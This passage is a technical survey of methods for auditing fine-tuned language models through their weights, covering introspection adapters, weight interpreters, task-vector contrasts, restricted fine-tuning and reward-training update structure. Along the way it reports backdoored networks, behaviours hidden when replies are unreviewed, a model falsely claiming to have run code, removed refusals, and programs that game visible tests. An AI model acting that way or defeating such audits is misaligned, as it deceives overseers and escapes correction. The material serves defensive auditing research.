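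Shenoy and colleagues took a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour and used it as the base for new fine-tunes. They trained an adapter on those fine-tunes, without teaching it to report the AuditBench behaviour, and then applied it to the base itself, where there was no weight difference to describe. For the two behaviours they tried, the adapter still reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 0% without an adapter. When a fine-tune introduced the behaviour instead, the rates were 22% and 26%. An introspection adapter therefore describes the model it is attached to, so an auditor can't assume that a reported behaviour came from the latest training run.

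### Models that take weights as input

To read the weights themselves, a model has to receive them as data. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) trained networks to predict a fine-tune's data sources and accuracy from its LoRA matrices. One obstacle is that different matrices can represent the same update. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A),

so doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model unchanged. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert all equivalent versions to one standard form before making predictions. Such preparation seems to matter: *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) cites earlier work in which raw LoRA weights grouped poorly by subject, while the changes they caused in activations grouped well. Classification from weights can be very accurate. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) reports 97.9% on a large collection of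 LoRAs for an image generator, where an older method managed 35.8%. But a classifier returns a label, and somebody has to choose the possible labels.

*LoRAcles* (2026) introduced language models that take a LoRA's weights as input and answer questions about them in sentences. The model card *LoRAcle* documents a version for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

1. Decompose the weight difference in each layer and keep the 16 strongest directions for each of seven types of matrix. Keep only the side of each matrix that connects to the residual stream. With 48 layers this gives 5,376 directions.
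2. Give the base model a prompt with 5,376 placeholder tokens. Early in the network, add one direction to the vector at each placeholder, scaled to that vector's length.
3. Train a LoRA on the base model so that it answers questions about the fine-tune from these altered placeholders.

This method never runs the fine-tuned model. To check that the interpreter uses the directions it receives, the developers measured its loss on the correct answers for 181 new fine-tunes. The loss was 1.80 with the right directions, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with those of a different fine-tune, which correspond to average probabilities of about 17%, 8% and 7% per token. Directions from a different fine-tune raised the loss more than random ones did, which is good evidence that the answers depend on the content of the weights. Introspection adapters would benefit from the same test.

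The interpreter reliably recovers topics but often attaches the wrong name to an event. This may be partly because its input contains only one side of each matrix, so it doesn't show which input direction went with which output direction.

*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench and the first real success at stating triggers defined by their meaning. Its models can also describe some behaviours from full fine-tuning, and they improved steadily as the training set grew to 100,000 LoRAs. However, their descriptions sometimes include false claims and cover only the most prominent changes, which limits their use on a fine-tune that changed many things at once.

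In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) feed every row of a tiny transformer's weights to a language model, with no base model for comparison. The language model answers fixed questions about the weights, such as whether the network has dead neurons. They trained the language model only on networks with harmless defects, then tested it on backdoored ones. It separated backdoored from clean networks with an AUROC of 0.93 for one standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture that included disguised ones. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, more than nine in ten flagged networks would be clean. The networks had about 2,000 parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a full-sized language model.

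### False reports and how to check them

Introspection adapters often describe behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues found that these false reports tend to describe behaviours from the training set, especially when they applied the adapter to the base model. The training encourages false reports because every model in the set has a planted behaviour and every target answer describes one, so the adapter is never trained to report that a model has none. Accuracy also depends on which behaviours are in the training set. Adding benign roleplay cut the average rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

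To filter out invented claims, Shenoy and colleagues ask many differently worded questions, have Claude Sonnet 4.5 group the answers in batches of ten, and keep the claims that recur across batches. But invented claims can recur too. They tried this method on models trained to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. In one example, the first of the five final guesses was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a common invented claim from that adapter. The second guess, that the model complies uncritically with requests, was correct. An auditor can catch some recurring invented claims by running the adapter on the base model and several harmless fine-tunes, then discounting any claim that is just as common there.

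The auditor can also ask directly whether a model has a given behaviour. An adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained partly on yes/no questions answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But if only one of five candidate behaviours is real, and the adapter is wrong 10% of the time on real and invented ones alike, about three in ten of its "yes" answers will be false.

As with Khilar's search, someone who controls the released weights can defeat the adapter. An auditor needs to test a worrying report with the adapter removed, because the adapter itself changes how the model behaves. For example, if the report is that the model adds errors when asked to fix spelling, the auditor can give the same misspelt texts to the fine-tuned model and its base model, then count the errors in each output. Such a test may miss a behaviour that depends on a trigger, and the adapter's report will seldom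 include the trigger.

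## Testing a suspected trait with task vectors

An investigator who already suspects a specific trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, can train a small model to flatter and measure how far the suspected model's weights moved in the same direction. The investigator then doesn't need to search the weight difference for whatever stands out. TRACE tests for harmful compliance in a similar way, but it needs several reference models of each kind. The method described here grew out of work on editing models and needs only two fine-tunes.

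### Arithmetic on whole models

The task vector for a task A is τ_A = θ_A − θ₀, where θ₀ are the base model's weights and θ_A are its weights after fine-tuning on A. Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a few simple operations on task vectors change what a model does, without further training.

| Operation | New weights | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | θ₀ + ατ_A | More or less of what training on A taught |
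| Negation | θ₀ − λτ_A | Less of A than the base model had |
| Addition | θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B | Both A and B |
| Analogy | θ₀ + τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) | Task D, where A is to B as C is to D |

For example, suppose a developer has hotel reviews with star ratings and restaurant reviews without them. Let task A be predicting the text of hotel reviews, B predicting hotel ratings, and C predicting the text of restaurant reviews. Then τ_B − τ_A should represent the skill of rating a review, with most of the hotel content subtracted out. Adding τ_C gives an estimate of the vector for rating restaurants, even though the developer has no examples of that task.

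### When the arithmetic works

Neural networks are far from linear, so it isn't obvious that adding weights should add skills. Over a small enough change, though, any smooth function is close to a straight line:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ.

Here J(x) is the table of how fast each output changes with each weight when the input is x. As long as the approximation holds, the effect of τ_A + τ_B is the effect of τ_A plus the effect of τ_B. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, bound the error for a model's activations. If we add a task vector at strength s, the error is at most

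½ C s²,

where C measures how sharply the activations curve as the strength goes from 0 to s. If C stays the same, doubling the strength makes the possible error four times as large. Short fine-tunes should therefore behave best, and *Model Merging* (2026) shows that their task vectors are approximately negative gradients, the direction in which the base model would first move.

Effects that add can still get in each other's way. Take a model with two weights and the output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The inputs for task A look like (1, 0) and those for task B look like (0, 1). If τ_A = (2, 0) and τ_B = (0, 3), adding τ_B does nothing to the output on task A's inputs. If τ_B = (1, 3), it raises that output by 1, even though this model is perfectly linear in its weights. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*,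 give the general formula for the linear approximation. Adding τ_B at strength α changes the outputs on task A's data by an average squared amount of

α² τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B,

where G_A is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over those data. They penalise this quantity during training, so that each new vector leaves the other tasks alone.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) defines the ideal case, weight disentanglement, as a combined model that behaves on one task's data as if that task's vector were the only one present, and behaves like the base model on data from none of the tasks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, comes close to this in a small region around its original weights. Replacing a model with its linear approximation improves disentanglement but makes the model worse at the individual tasks.

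These results are about skills with their own separate data, but flattery can appear in a conversation about anything. To test for flattery, we need training to move the weights in roughly the same direction whether the model learns to flatter from conversations about cooking or about tax. The theory of disentanglement doesn't guarantee this, so we have to check it by experiment.

Task vectors from different base models have no common coordinates, and often not even the same number of entries, so an investigator can't directly reuse one vector on every model. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compared the effects of fine-tuning instead. For six image–text models and eight tasks, they recorded how fine-tuning changed the similarity between each test image and each text prompt. The average cosine similarity between the resulting tables was 0.47 for the same task on different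 models and 0.23 for different tasks on the same model. Some pairs of tasks were harder to tell apart. Two tasks involving satellite and aerial images reached 0.57 on the same model, higher than the average for one task across models.

Fine-tuning on a given task has a partly predictable effect on different models. To test a suspected model's weights for flattery, however, an investigator has to train the flattery vector on that model's own base model, or on a close relative whose weights share the same coordinates.

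### Subtracting the opposite trait

The obvious test is to train one model to flatter and compare its task vector with the suspect's. A better one uses two models.

1. Write a set of ordinary questions. Have a model answer them under a system prompt that asks for the trait, then again under one that asks for its opposite.
2. Remove the system prompts. Fine-tune the base model on the first set of answers to get θ₊, and separately on the second set to get θ₋.
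3. Subtract one from the other. The base weights cancel, so the contrast is w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋.
4. Compute the cosine between w and the suspect's weight difference τ,

cos(w, τ) = (w · τ) / (‖w‖ ‖τ‖).

5. Do the same for several harmless fine-tunes, to learn what scores are normal.

A example with two-component task vectors shows why it helps to also train a model toward the opposite trait. The first component represents everything that comes with learning to answer this kind of question in this format, and the second represents the trait. If τ₊ = (3, 1) and τ₋ = (3, −1), both models learned the format but moved in opposite directions on the trait. The contrast, τ₊ − τ₋, is (0, 2). The next step is to compare a suspect that has the trait with a harmless control that learned only the format.

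| Model | Weight difference | Cosine with τ₊ | Cosine with the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | (1, 2) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Harmless control | (4, 0) | 0.95 | 0 |

The harmless model looks more like a flatterer than the real flatterer does when both are compared with τ₊. This false alarm happens because most of τ₊ is format. Subtracting τ₋ from τ₊ removes the format, which both share, and leaves nothing that resembles the harmless control.

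In a real model, each training run also leaves random variation in the weights, and the contrast contains the variation from both runs. This noise lowers the scores of suspects that have the trait, but it shouldn't raise the scores of harmless models, because it is unrelated to them. Other systematic differences between the two sets of answers are a bigger problem. If the flattering answers are also warmer and longer, the contrast partly measures warmth and length, and a model trained to be friendly could score highly without flattering anyone. The harmless fine-tunes in the last step should include some models trained this way.

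How much else the suspect learned also affects its score. A lower learning rate does little harm by itself, because multiplying a weight difference by a constant doesn't change its cosine. But suppose the suspect also learned a lot of ordinary material, and its difference is (20, 2). It has moved exactly as far along the trait as the suspect in the table, yet it scores only 0.10. Dividing w · τ by the length of w alone gives 2 in both cases, so an investigator should look at this number as well.

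Before using a contrast to measure anything, it makes sense to check that it contains the trait by adding it to the base model and seeing whether the model starts to flatter.

### Sycophancy and emergent misalignment

Fierro and Roger (2025) developed this procedure in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, mainly to change a model's behaviour. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They derived the vectors for both methods from the same narrow sets of questions and tested them on quite different questions.

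Activation steering had only a weak effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on the unfamiliar questions. Adding the contrast to the weights worked better, especially at changing the content of the answer and not just its tone. In another experiment, a model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user always suggested the right answer, and was then tested on conversations in which the user was always wrong. Editing the weights again did more than activation steering to undo the habit of agreeing.

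They also made vectors for "evil" behaviour. On multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions, activation steering generalized less well when the model had to answer directly. When the model reasoned first, activation steering made its reasoning and final choice disagree more often.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a weight edit can shift activations a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others, whereas a steering vector shifts them equally on all prompts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that a small weight change is equivalent, to first order, to a shift in activations, though the equivalence may break down for large changes. In Kunda and colleagues' version, that shift depends on the input. They can turn it into an ordinary steering vector only by averaging it over many inputs, which loses whatever was particular to each one.

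A refusal experiment by other researchers fits this explanation. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied contrastive weight steering to the MLP output matrices of six chat models to make them refuse requests for help with crime. The steered models refused 71–87% of these requests and 3–18% of harmless prompts. With activation steering, the models refused 65–90% of the criminal requests and 22–68% of the harmless prompts. A gated version of activation steering, which adds the vector only when a classifier flags the prompt, cut refusals of harmless prompts to about 2% on one Llama model but left them at 49% on another. Selectivity therefore explains a good part of weight steering's advantage, but it isn't unique to weight steering.

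These experiments show that adding a trait's contrast to a model produces the behaviour. Detecting the trait also requires that other people's training runs, on other data, move the weights in the same direction when they install it.

Fierro and Roger tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns from narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned models on data known to cause it and on control data, then compared each weight difference with an "evil" contrast. They built some contrasts from the misalignment datasets themselves and others from simple personality questions. With a few odd exceptions, the cosine between the weight difference and the contrast predicted which models had learned from the harmful data. The result is more impressive for the personality questions, because they didn't involve code or any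 other subject in the suspect data. The method also doesn't require the investigator to find a prompt that makes the suspect model misbehave.

Fierro and Roger call the score a single, perhaps unreliable number that doesn't help anyone decide what to do next. They also worry that, because people chose the examples, it may detect the kind of misalignment people can recognise and miss subtler kinds. They expect it to fail on a model that works out harmful plans by reasoning during a conversation, if training never encouraged a harmful character. In that case, the weights might contain nothing that matches an "evil" vector. Whether a trait like this amounts to an objective is a separate question.

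### Scores that mislead

Chance is the wrong standard for these cosines because almost any two fine-tunes of the same base will look related by it. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.00003. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and computed the gradient that makes misaligned answers more probable than aligned ones on general questions, then measured how well various weight changes lined up with it.

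| Weight change | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| First training step on insecure code, with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0316 |
| First training step on harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| First training step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Three broadly misaligned models scored five to seven times lower than the first step of training on insecure code. An investigator who applied a threshold to this score would have flagged harmless chat training and cleared all three misaligned models. These scores compare models with a gradient, whereas Fierro and Roger's compare finished fine-tunes with one another. A long run probably moves in many directions that its first step did not, so very short reference runs call for caution, even though the linear approximation works best for them.

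Pairing also revealed a difference in the gradients here, but it didn't lead to the expected difference in behaviour. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version pointed more towards misalignment in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, although the difference was only about 7% as large as what the two steps had in common. After 375 steps, a judge model rated 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned for models trained on the insecure version, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational one.

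A trait's direction also depends on how it was installed. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 LoRAs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Paul used DPO to train some to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. A simple classifier given summaries of the weights separated the two kinds perfectly, and also separated both from healthy models, though the main test had only 11 models. Paul made ten of the 38 LoRAs without training, by writing activation-steering vectors directly into the weights. A classifier trained on the DPO models scored all ten lower than every DPO model. This was a severe test, since the ten models could no longer produce coherent text, but it still suggests that an investigator who doesn't know how the suspect model was trained should build contrasts with more than one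 training method.

A low score can't rule out the trait, because different weight changes can have the same effect. In the two-weight model from earlier, τ = (1, 0) and τ = (0, 1) both raise the output by 1 when the input is (1, 1), even though their cosine is 0.

### Learning speed as evidence

An investigator can also try to train the trait into a suspect model and see how easily it learns. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose that a model that already has a behaviour in some contexts will need less training to show it in all of them. This difference disappears if the training is too powerful, because any model can then learn the behaviour. They therefore train only a small, random share of the trainable parameters, often between 3% and 25%, and freeze the rest.

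They fine-tune for 100 steps on blatant examples of the behaviour, and a judge model scores the result on new prompts. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so they divide by the score from training all the parameters:

R = (score after training a small share) / (score after training everything).

If the restricted run scores 32 and the full run scores 50, R is 0.64. This number means little until the investigator has repeated the test on another model or behaviour for comparison.

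| Model | Hidden behaviour | Comparison | Share trained where the difference was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | Flattery, laziness and others, only when nobody reviews the replies | Twins without the behaviour | 3–10% for most |
| Seven AuditBench models | Hallucinated citations, for example | Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27B | Apparent distress in long conversations | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
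| Qwen3.6-35B | Claims to have run code that it did not run | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5% |

The last two rows matter most, because nobody planted those behaviours. In the Qwen model, R was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending drugs. This agrees with an earlier large-scale search over prompts, which found some that made the model falsely claim to have run code but none that produced the other two behaviours.

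The first row shows that the method can detect a behaviour that questioning a model misses. Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the hidden behaviour, and the models with the behaviour revealed it no more often than their twins. The restricted fine-tune distinguished them without using the system prompts that trigger the behaviour. The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly either. For an AuditBench model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing advanced models quickly.

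However, the useful share of parameters changes from row to row, and an investigator who tries seven or eight shares has seven or eight chances to see a difference. Kane and colleagues do not give rates of false alarms or misses. They also selected AuditBench models that already showed the behaviour clearly, and in one test their lazy model had trouble learning laziness, the trait it already had. As with the contrast, the investigator has to suspect the behaviour and supply examples of it, and a positive result doesn't identify the trigger.

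Fast learning by itself also doesn't show when the model acquired the behaviour, which could date from pretraining. Running the same test on the model from just before the training run would settle this, if those weights are available. The method would then compare two models, as the other methods do.

### A trace can outlast the behaviour

A model can score high on the contrast because training did move its weights along this direction, yet no longer behave that way. Later training can cancel the behaviour without removing the change to the weights. For example, Khilar's method ranked a trigger first in a model whose backdoor no longer worked. An August 2026 paper directly measured the same kind of mismatch between weights and behaviour.

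Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, started with five chat models and edited their weights to stop them refusing harmful requests. There is a direction d in the residual stream that is associated with refusal, and the edit removes what each writer matrix W adds along it:

W_edited = W − d dᵀW.

In two of the models, they weakened this part instead of removing it, and the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned every weight of the edited models for 1,024 steps on a general instruction dataset in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal, and the refusal rate rose to 61%.

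If training had simply reversed the edit, the writers would add to the stream along d as strongly as before. Glass and colleagues measured how much of that strength had returned:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_later‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

A ρ of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the strength is fully back. Averaged over the models, the edit had lost 69% of its effect on behaviour, while ρ averaged 0.01 and never exceeded 0.02. In SOLAR-10.7B, the refusal rate returned to its original level even though the edit was still there.

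We can work out what this would do to a trait score. Call the edit E and the later training update U, so that the total difference from the original model is E + U. The amount of the edit that remains, measured along its own direction, is

(E + U) · E / ‖E‖² = 1 + U · E / ‖E‖².

Glass and colleagues found that later training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in each of their 20 runs, so this amount stayed above 0.99. An investigator looking for the "refusal removed" edit in the weights would find almost all of it in a model that had mostly gone back to refusing. The cosine might fall somewhat, but only because U makes the total difference longer.

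Not all later training restored the behaviour. When Glass and colleagues used reward training on a different dataset, the refusal rate stayed at 7%. They suggest that recovery depends on how strongly the new training pushes against the edit. They did not find out how the models recovered, and they made the edit by calculation, so the result may not apply exactly to a trait that a model learned by fine-tuning.

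After finding a high trait score, researchers therefore have to test what the model does now. If the trait doesn't appear, a sensible next step would be to use Kane and colleagues' method to check whether the behaviour returns after a small amount of restricted training, and whether it does so faster than in the base model. If both are true, the trait was probably dormant rather than gone.

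## What reward training does to the weights

Most of the models discussed so far learned from written answers. A reward-trained model learns from its own answers, and the developer supplies only a score for each one. Its weight difference is therefore a less direct record of what the developer wanted.

### From a score to a weight change

Take one problem and let the model write G responses. An automatic check gives response i a reward rᵢ. The training step subtracts the group's average reward,

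Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G.

The result is called the advantage, and it is positive for better-than-average responses.

For one matrix, let xᵢₜ be the vector that the matrix reads at position t of response i. Let eᵢₜ be the error signal at that position, meaning the change in the matrix's output that would make the response more probable. The update is

ΔW = (η/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ eᵢₜ xᵢₜᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. The update is thus an average, over the responses, of advantage × error signal × input. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, derive the same form. They describe reward training as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with a positive or negative weight on each. Real systems also limit the size of each step, and some penalise moving away from the starting model, but neither addition carries further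 information about the reward rule.

The reward enters this formula only through the advantages Aᵢ. Suppose a model writes four programs, and the reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, giving scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. If rewarding programs that pass the visible tests would give the same scores, the advantages are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 under both rules, and both rules change every weight by the same amount. If the rules agree on every response throughout training, and both runs use the same random numbers, the final models are identical, so examining the weights cannot show which rule the developer used.

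The two rules differ once the model writes a fifth program that passes the visible tests by listing the expected answers.

| Program | Score for "correct" | Advantage | Score for "passes the visible tests" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 (lists the answers) | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Rewarding correctness makes the trick less likely, while rewarding passing the visible tests makes it more likely. After this step the two models write different responses, so their training runs diverge. Before this step, the developer's choice of reward rule has not affected the model. The model's weights determine what it would do on a new problem where the trick works, so anyone who has them can test it.

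Many training methods also remove the scale of the reward by dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Scoring 10 for success and −5 for failure then gives the same update as scoring 1 and 0.

If every response to a problem gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the problem leaves no mark. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give the average update for a problem that the model solves a fraction p of the time. For the simplest method, it is proportional to

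p(1 − p)(g_S − g_F),

where g_S is the average gradient of the successful responses and g_F that of the failed ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a problem solved half the time and about 0.02 for one solved 2% of the time. The weight difference therefore mostly reflects problems that the model could already solve sometimes.

The subtraction matters even more to an investigator because it tends to cancel whatever the successes and failures have in common. In supervised training, a word that appears in a thousand prompts leaves a strong mark on the readers. In reward training, the word appears in the prompts of both successes and failures, so it should leave a mark mainly where the two kinds of response used it differently. Khilar's search for triggers worked on models trained on written answers, and its success rate may not carry over to reward-trained models.

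Failed responses also contribute a large part of the weight change. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) split the gradient into a part from better-than-average responses and a part from worse-than-average ones. The two parts were similar in size, but the part from worse responses was closer in direction to the total, at an average angle of 28.0° compared with 40.5°. A direction decoded from a reward-trained model may therefore represent something that training discouraged, and the SVD does not determine the sign needed to tell whether it was encouraged or discouraged.

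### How many stored weights change

Reward training leaves many of the weights in released model files exactly as they were. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and three given supervised training on written answers, with the models they started from. RLVR left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

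Rounding explains much of this. Model files usually store weights in bfloat16, which has only about two or three significant decimal digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that a weight w has to move by roughly |w|/256 before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical learning rate in reward training is 0.000003, and Adam moves each weight by about that much per step, so this weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. In five models of up to 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

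During training, the computer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more steps would cross the threshold, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The unchanged entries are therefore poor evidence that training didn't update those weights. The erased changes matter little to an investigator, though, because the released model runs on the rounded weights and so isn't affected by them.

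A high proportion of unchanged weights doesn't prove that a model is reward-trained. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one supervised model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one reward-trained model with 46.5%. That paper counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than a fixed amount, whereas Zhu and colleagues scaled the cutoff to the size of the weight. For the reward-trained model DeepScaleR, the fixed cutoff gives 77.4% unchanged and the scaled one 53.8%, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

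### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether separate runs change the same weights. They took five RLVR models that shared a 1.5-billion-parameter base but differed in training data and algorithm. They measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of weights that both runs changed by the number that at least one changed. The table gives the average overlap for the 13th block, along with the overlap expected if each run had changed weights at random.

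| Matrix | Measured overlap | Random baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.552 | 0.373 | 0.179 |
| Key | 0.580 | 0.413 | 0.167 |
| Query | 0.580 | 0.430 | 0.150 |
| MLP gate | 0.575 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| MLP up | 0.578 | 0.443 | 0.135 |
| MLP down | 0.585 | 0.453 | 0.132 |
| Value | 0.597 | 0.467 | 0.130 |

The baseline is high because each run changes so many weights. If two runs each change a random 60% of a matrix, they share 36% of its entries and together cover 84%, which gives an overlap of 0.43. A measured overlap of 0.58 would mean that they share 44% of the entries, moderately more than the 36% expected by chance.

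Since the runs used different data and algorithms, the obvious source of their agreement is the base model they share. Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the coordinates of two layers in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, without changing what the model computes, and then training it with the same kind of reward. In the altered layers, the overlap between the locations of this run's changes and those of an ordinary run fell to the level expected by chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. The locations of the changes therefore depend on how the base model's weights are arranged, and are little evidence of what the reward was for.

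Zhu and colleagues conclude that the base model's geometry steers the updates. Rounding could explain at least part of the result more simply. A small weight needs only a small movement before its stored value changes, and every run from the same base starts with the same small weights. The experiment that changes the coordinates can't separate the two explanations, because it also changes which entries are small. Repeating the overlap measurement on the higher-precision copies of the weights would help separate them.

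Two runs can also change the same entries in quite different ways. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of reward-trained models. The models in each pair shared a base and were both trained in mathematics, but their updates were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. Averaging the weights of two such 7-billion-parameter models produced a model that did worse at school mathematics than the two originals did on average, whereas averaging two supervised models helped.

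This is a problem for the trait scores that compare a suspect model with a reference model by cosine similarity. If an investigator trains a reference model to exploit its tests, a suspect that learned the same habit from its own reward training might still score close to zero. The investigator would need a set of harmless reward-trained models to tell whether such a score is unusual.

### One direction per matrix

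The strongest singular directions look more promising. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reduced each matrix of the weight difference to its strongest part and then enlarged that part to the size of the whole difference. The new weights are

W_base + ‖ΔW‖ u₁v₁ᵀ,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Across a range of models and reward-training algorithms, the reduced models reached on average 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones on reasoning problems.

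Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but they divided the reduced model's accuracy by the trained model's, which gives a higher figure. If the base model scores 40% and the trained one 50%, a reduced model at 99% of the trained accuracy scores 49.5% and has still recovered 95% of the gain. Models trained on written answers, or on the outputs of a stronger model, needed many more directions.

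On one geometry problem, the base model gave the wrong area for a triangle. The fully trained and reduced models both began with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and got the right answer. The direction seems to switch on a style of working, probably one that the base model could already produce. Other directions can do this too. When Cai and colleagues tried other strong directions one at a time, several also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the strongest did.

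Robot controllers show a similar pattern. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and kept the four strongest directions of each matrix in one group of modules. On one benchmark, reward training of these modules raised the success rate of the model GR00T from 62.4% to 81.6%. Keeping only the four directions gave 81.2%, and keeping only the others gave 65.2%. But on another benchmark, where training raised success from 75.6% to 84.8%, the other directions alone reached 81.2%.

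Cai and colleagues' formula enlarges the strongest part of the weight difference to the size of the whole difference. The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, so if the strongest part holds 4% of the energy, the formula multiplies it by five. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining parts hold almost all the energy, and that the strongest part has too little effect without rescaling. The reduced model therefore contains one direction at several times its trained strength, whereas rank truncation of the AuditBench models kept the direction at its original strength.

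Ye and colleagues then measured what the reduced models had lost. Each cell gives the fully trained model's score, followed by the reduced model's.

| Model | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Safety (SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
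| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

Most scores fell by three to seven points, with two exceptions. Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math followed instructions better after the reduction, and the Llama model improved on everything except instruction following, gaining 21 points on safety. Ye and colleagues note that the Llama model had also gone through two rounds of supervised training, so its strongest direction reflects that training as well as the reward.

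They conclude that the weaker parts of the update are responsible for safety and general knowledge, but enlarging any single direction several times might do the same general damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, presumably the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scores 78.3 on safety, slightly above the fully trained model, so reward training had added no safety for the weaker parts to hold. In the four models without the extra supervised training, knowledge scores also fell by about as much as safety scores. A random direction of the same size would be a simple control.

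Another experiment by Ye and colleagues gives a better reason to keep the weaker parts. Every ten training steps, they reduced the accumulated update to its strongest part and continued training from there. The model earned much lower rewards during training than one trained normally, but did almost as well on test problems. Some of what the weaker parts contain therefore seems to help only on the training problems, so rank truncation could discard evidence that a model has learned to exploit a peculiarity of those problems.

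### Why one direction might dominate

Ye and colleagues explain the result by noting that the gradient for each token is a product of two vectors, so it has rank 1, and the update is an average of such products. But an average of rank-1 matrices need not have rank 1:

```
½ | 1  0 |  +  ½ | 0  0 |  =  | 0.5   0  |
  | 0  0 |       | 0  1 |     |  0   0.5 |
```

The result has two directions of equal strength. The argument also applies unchanged to supervised training, where Cai and colleagues found no dominant direction. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory to explain their findings.

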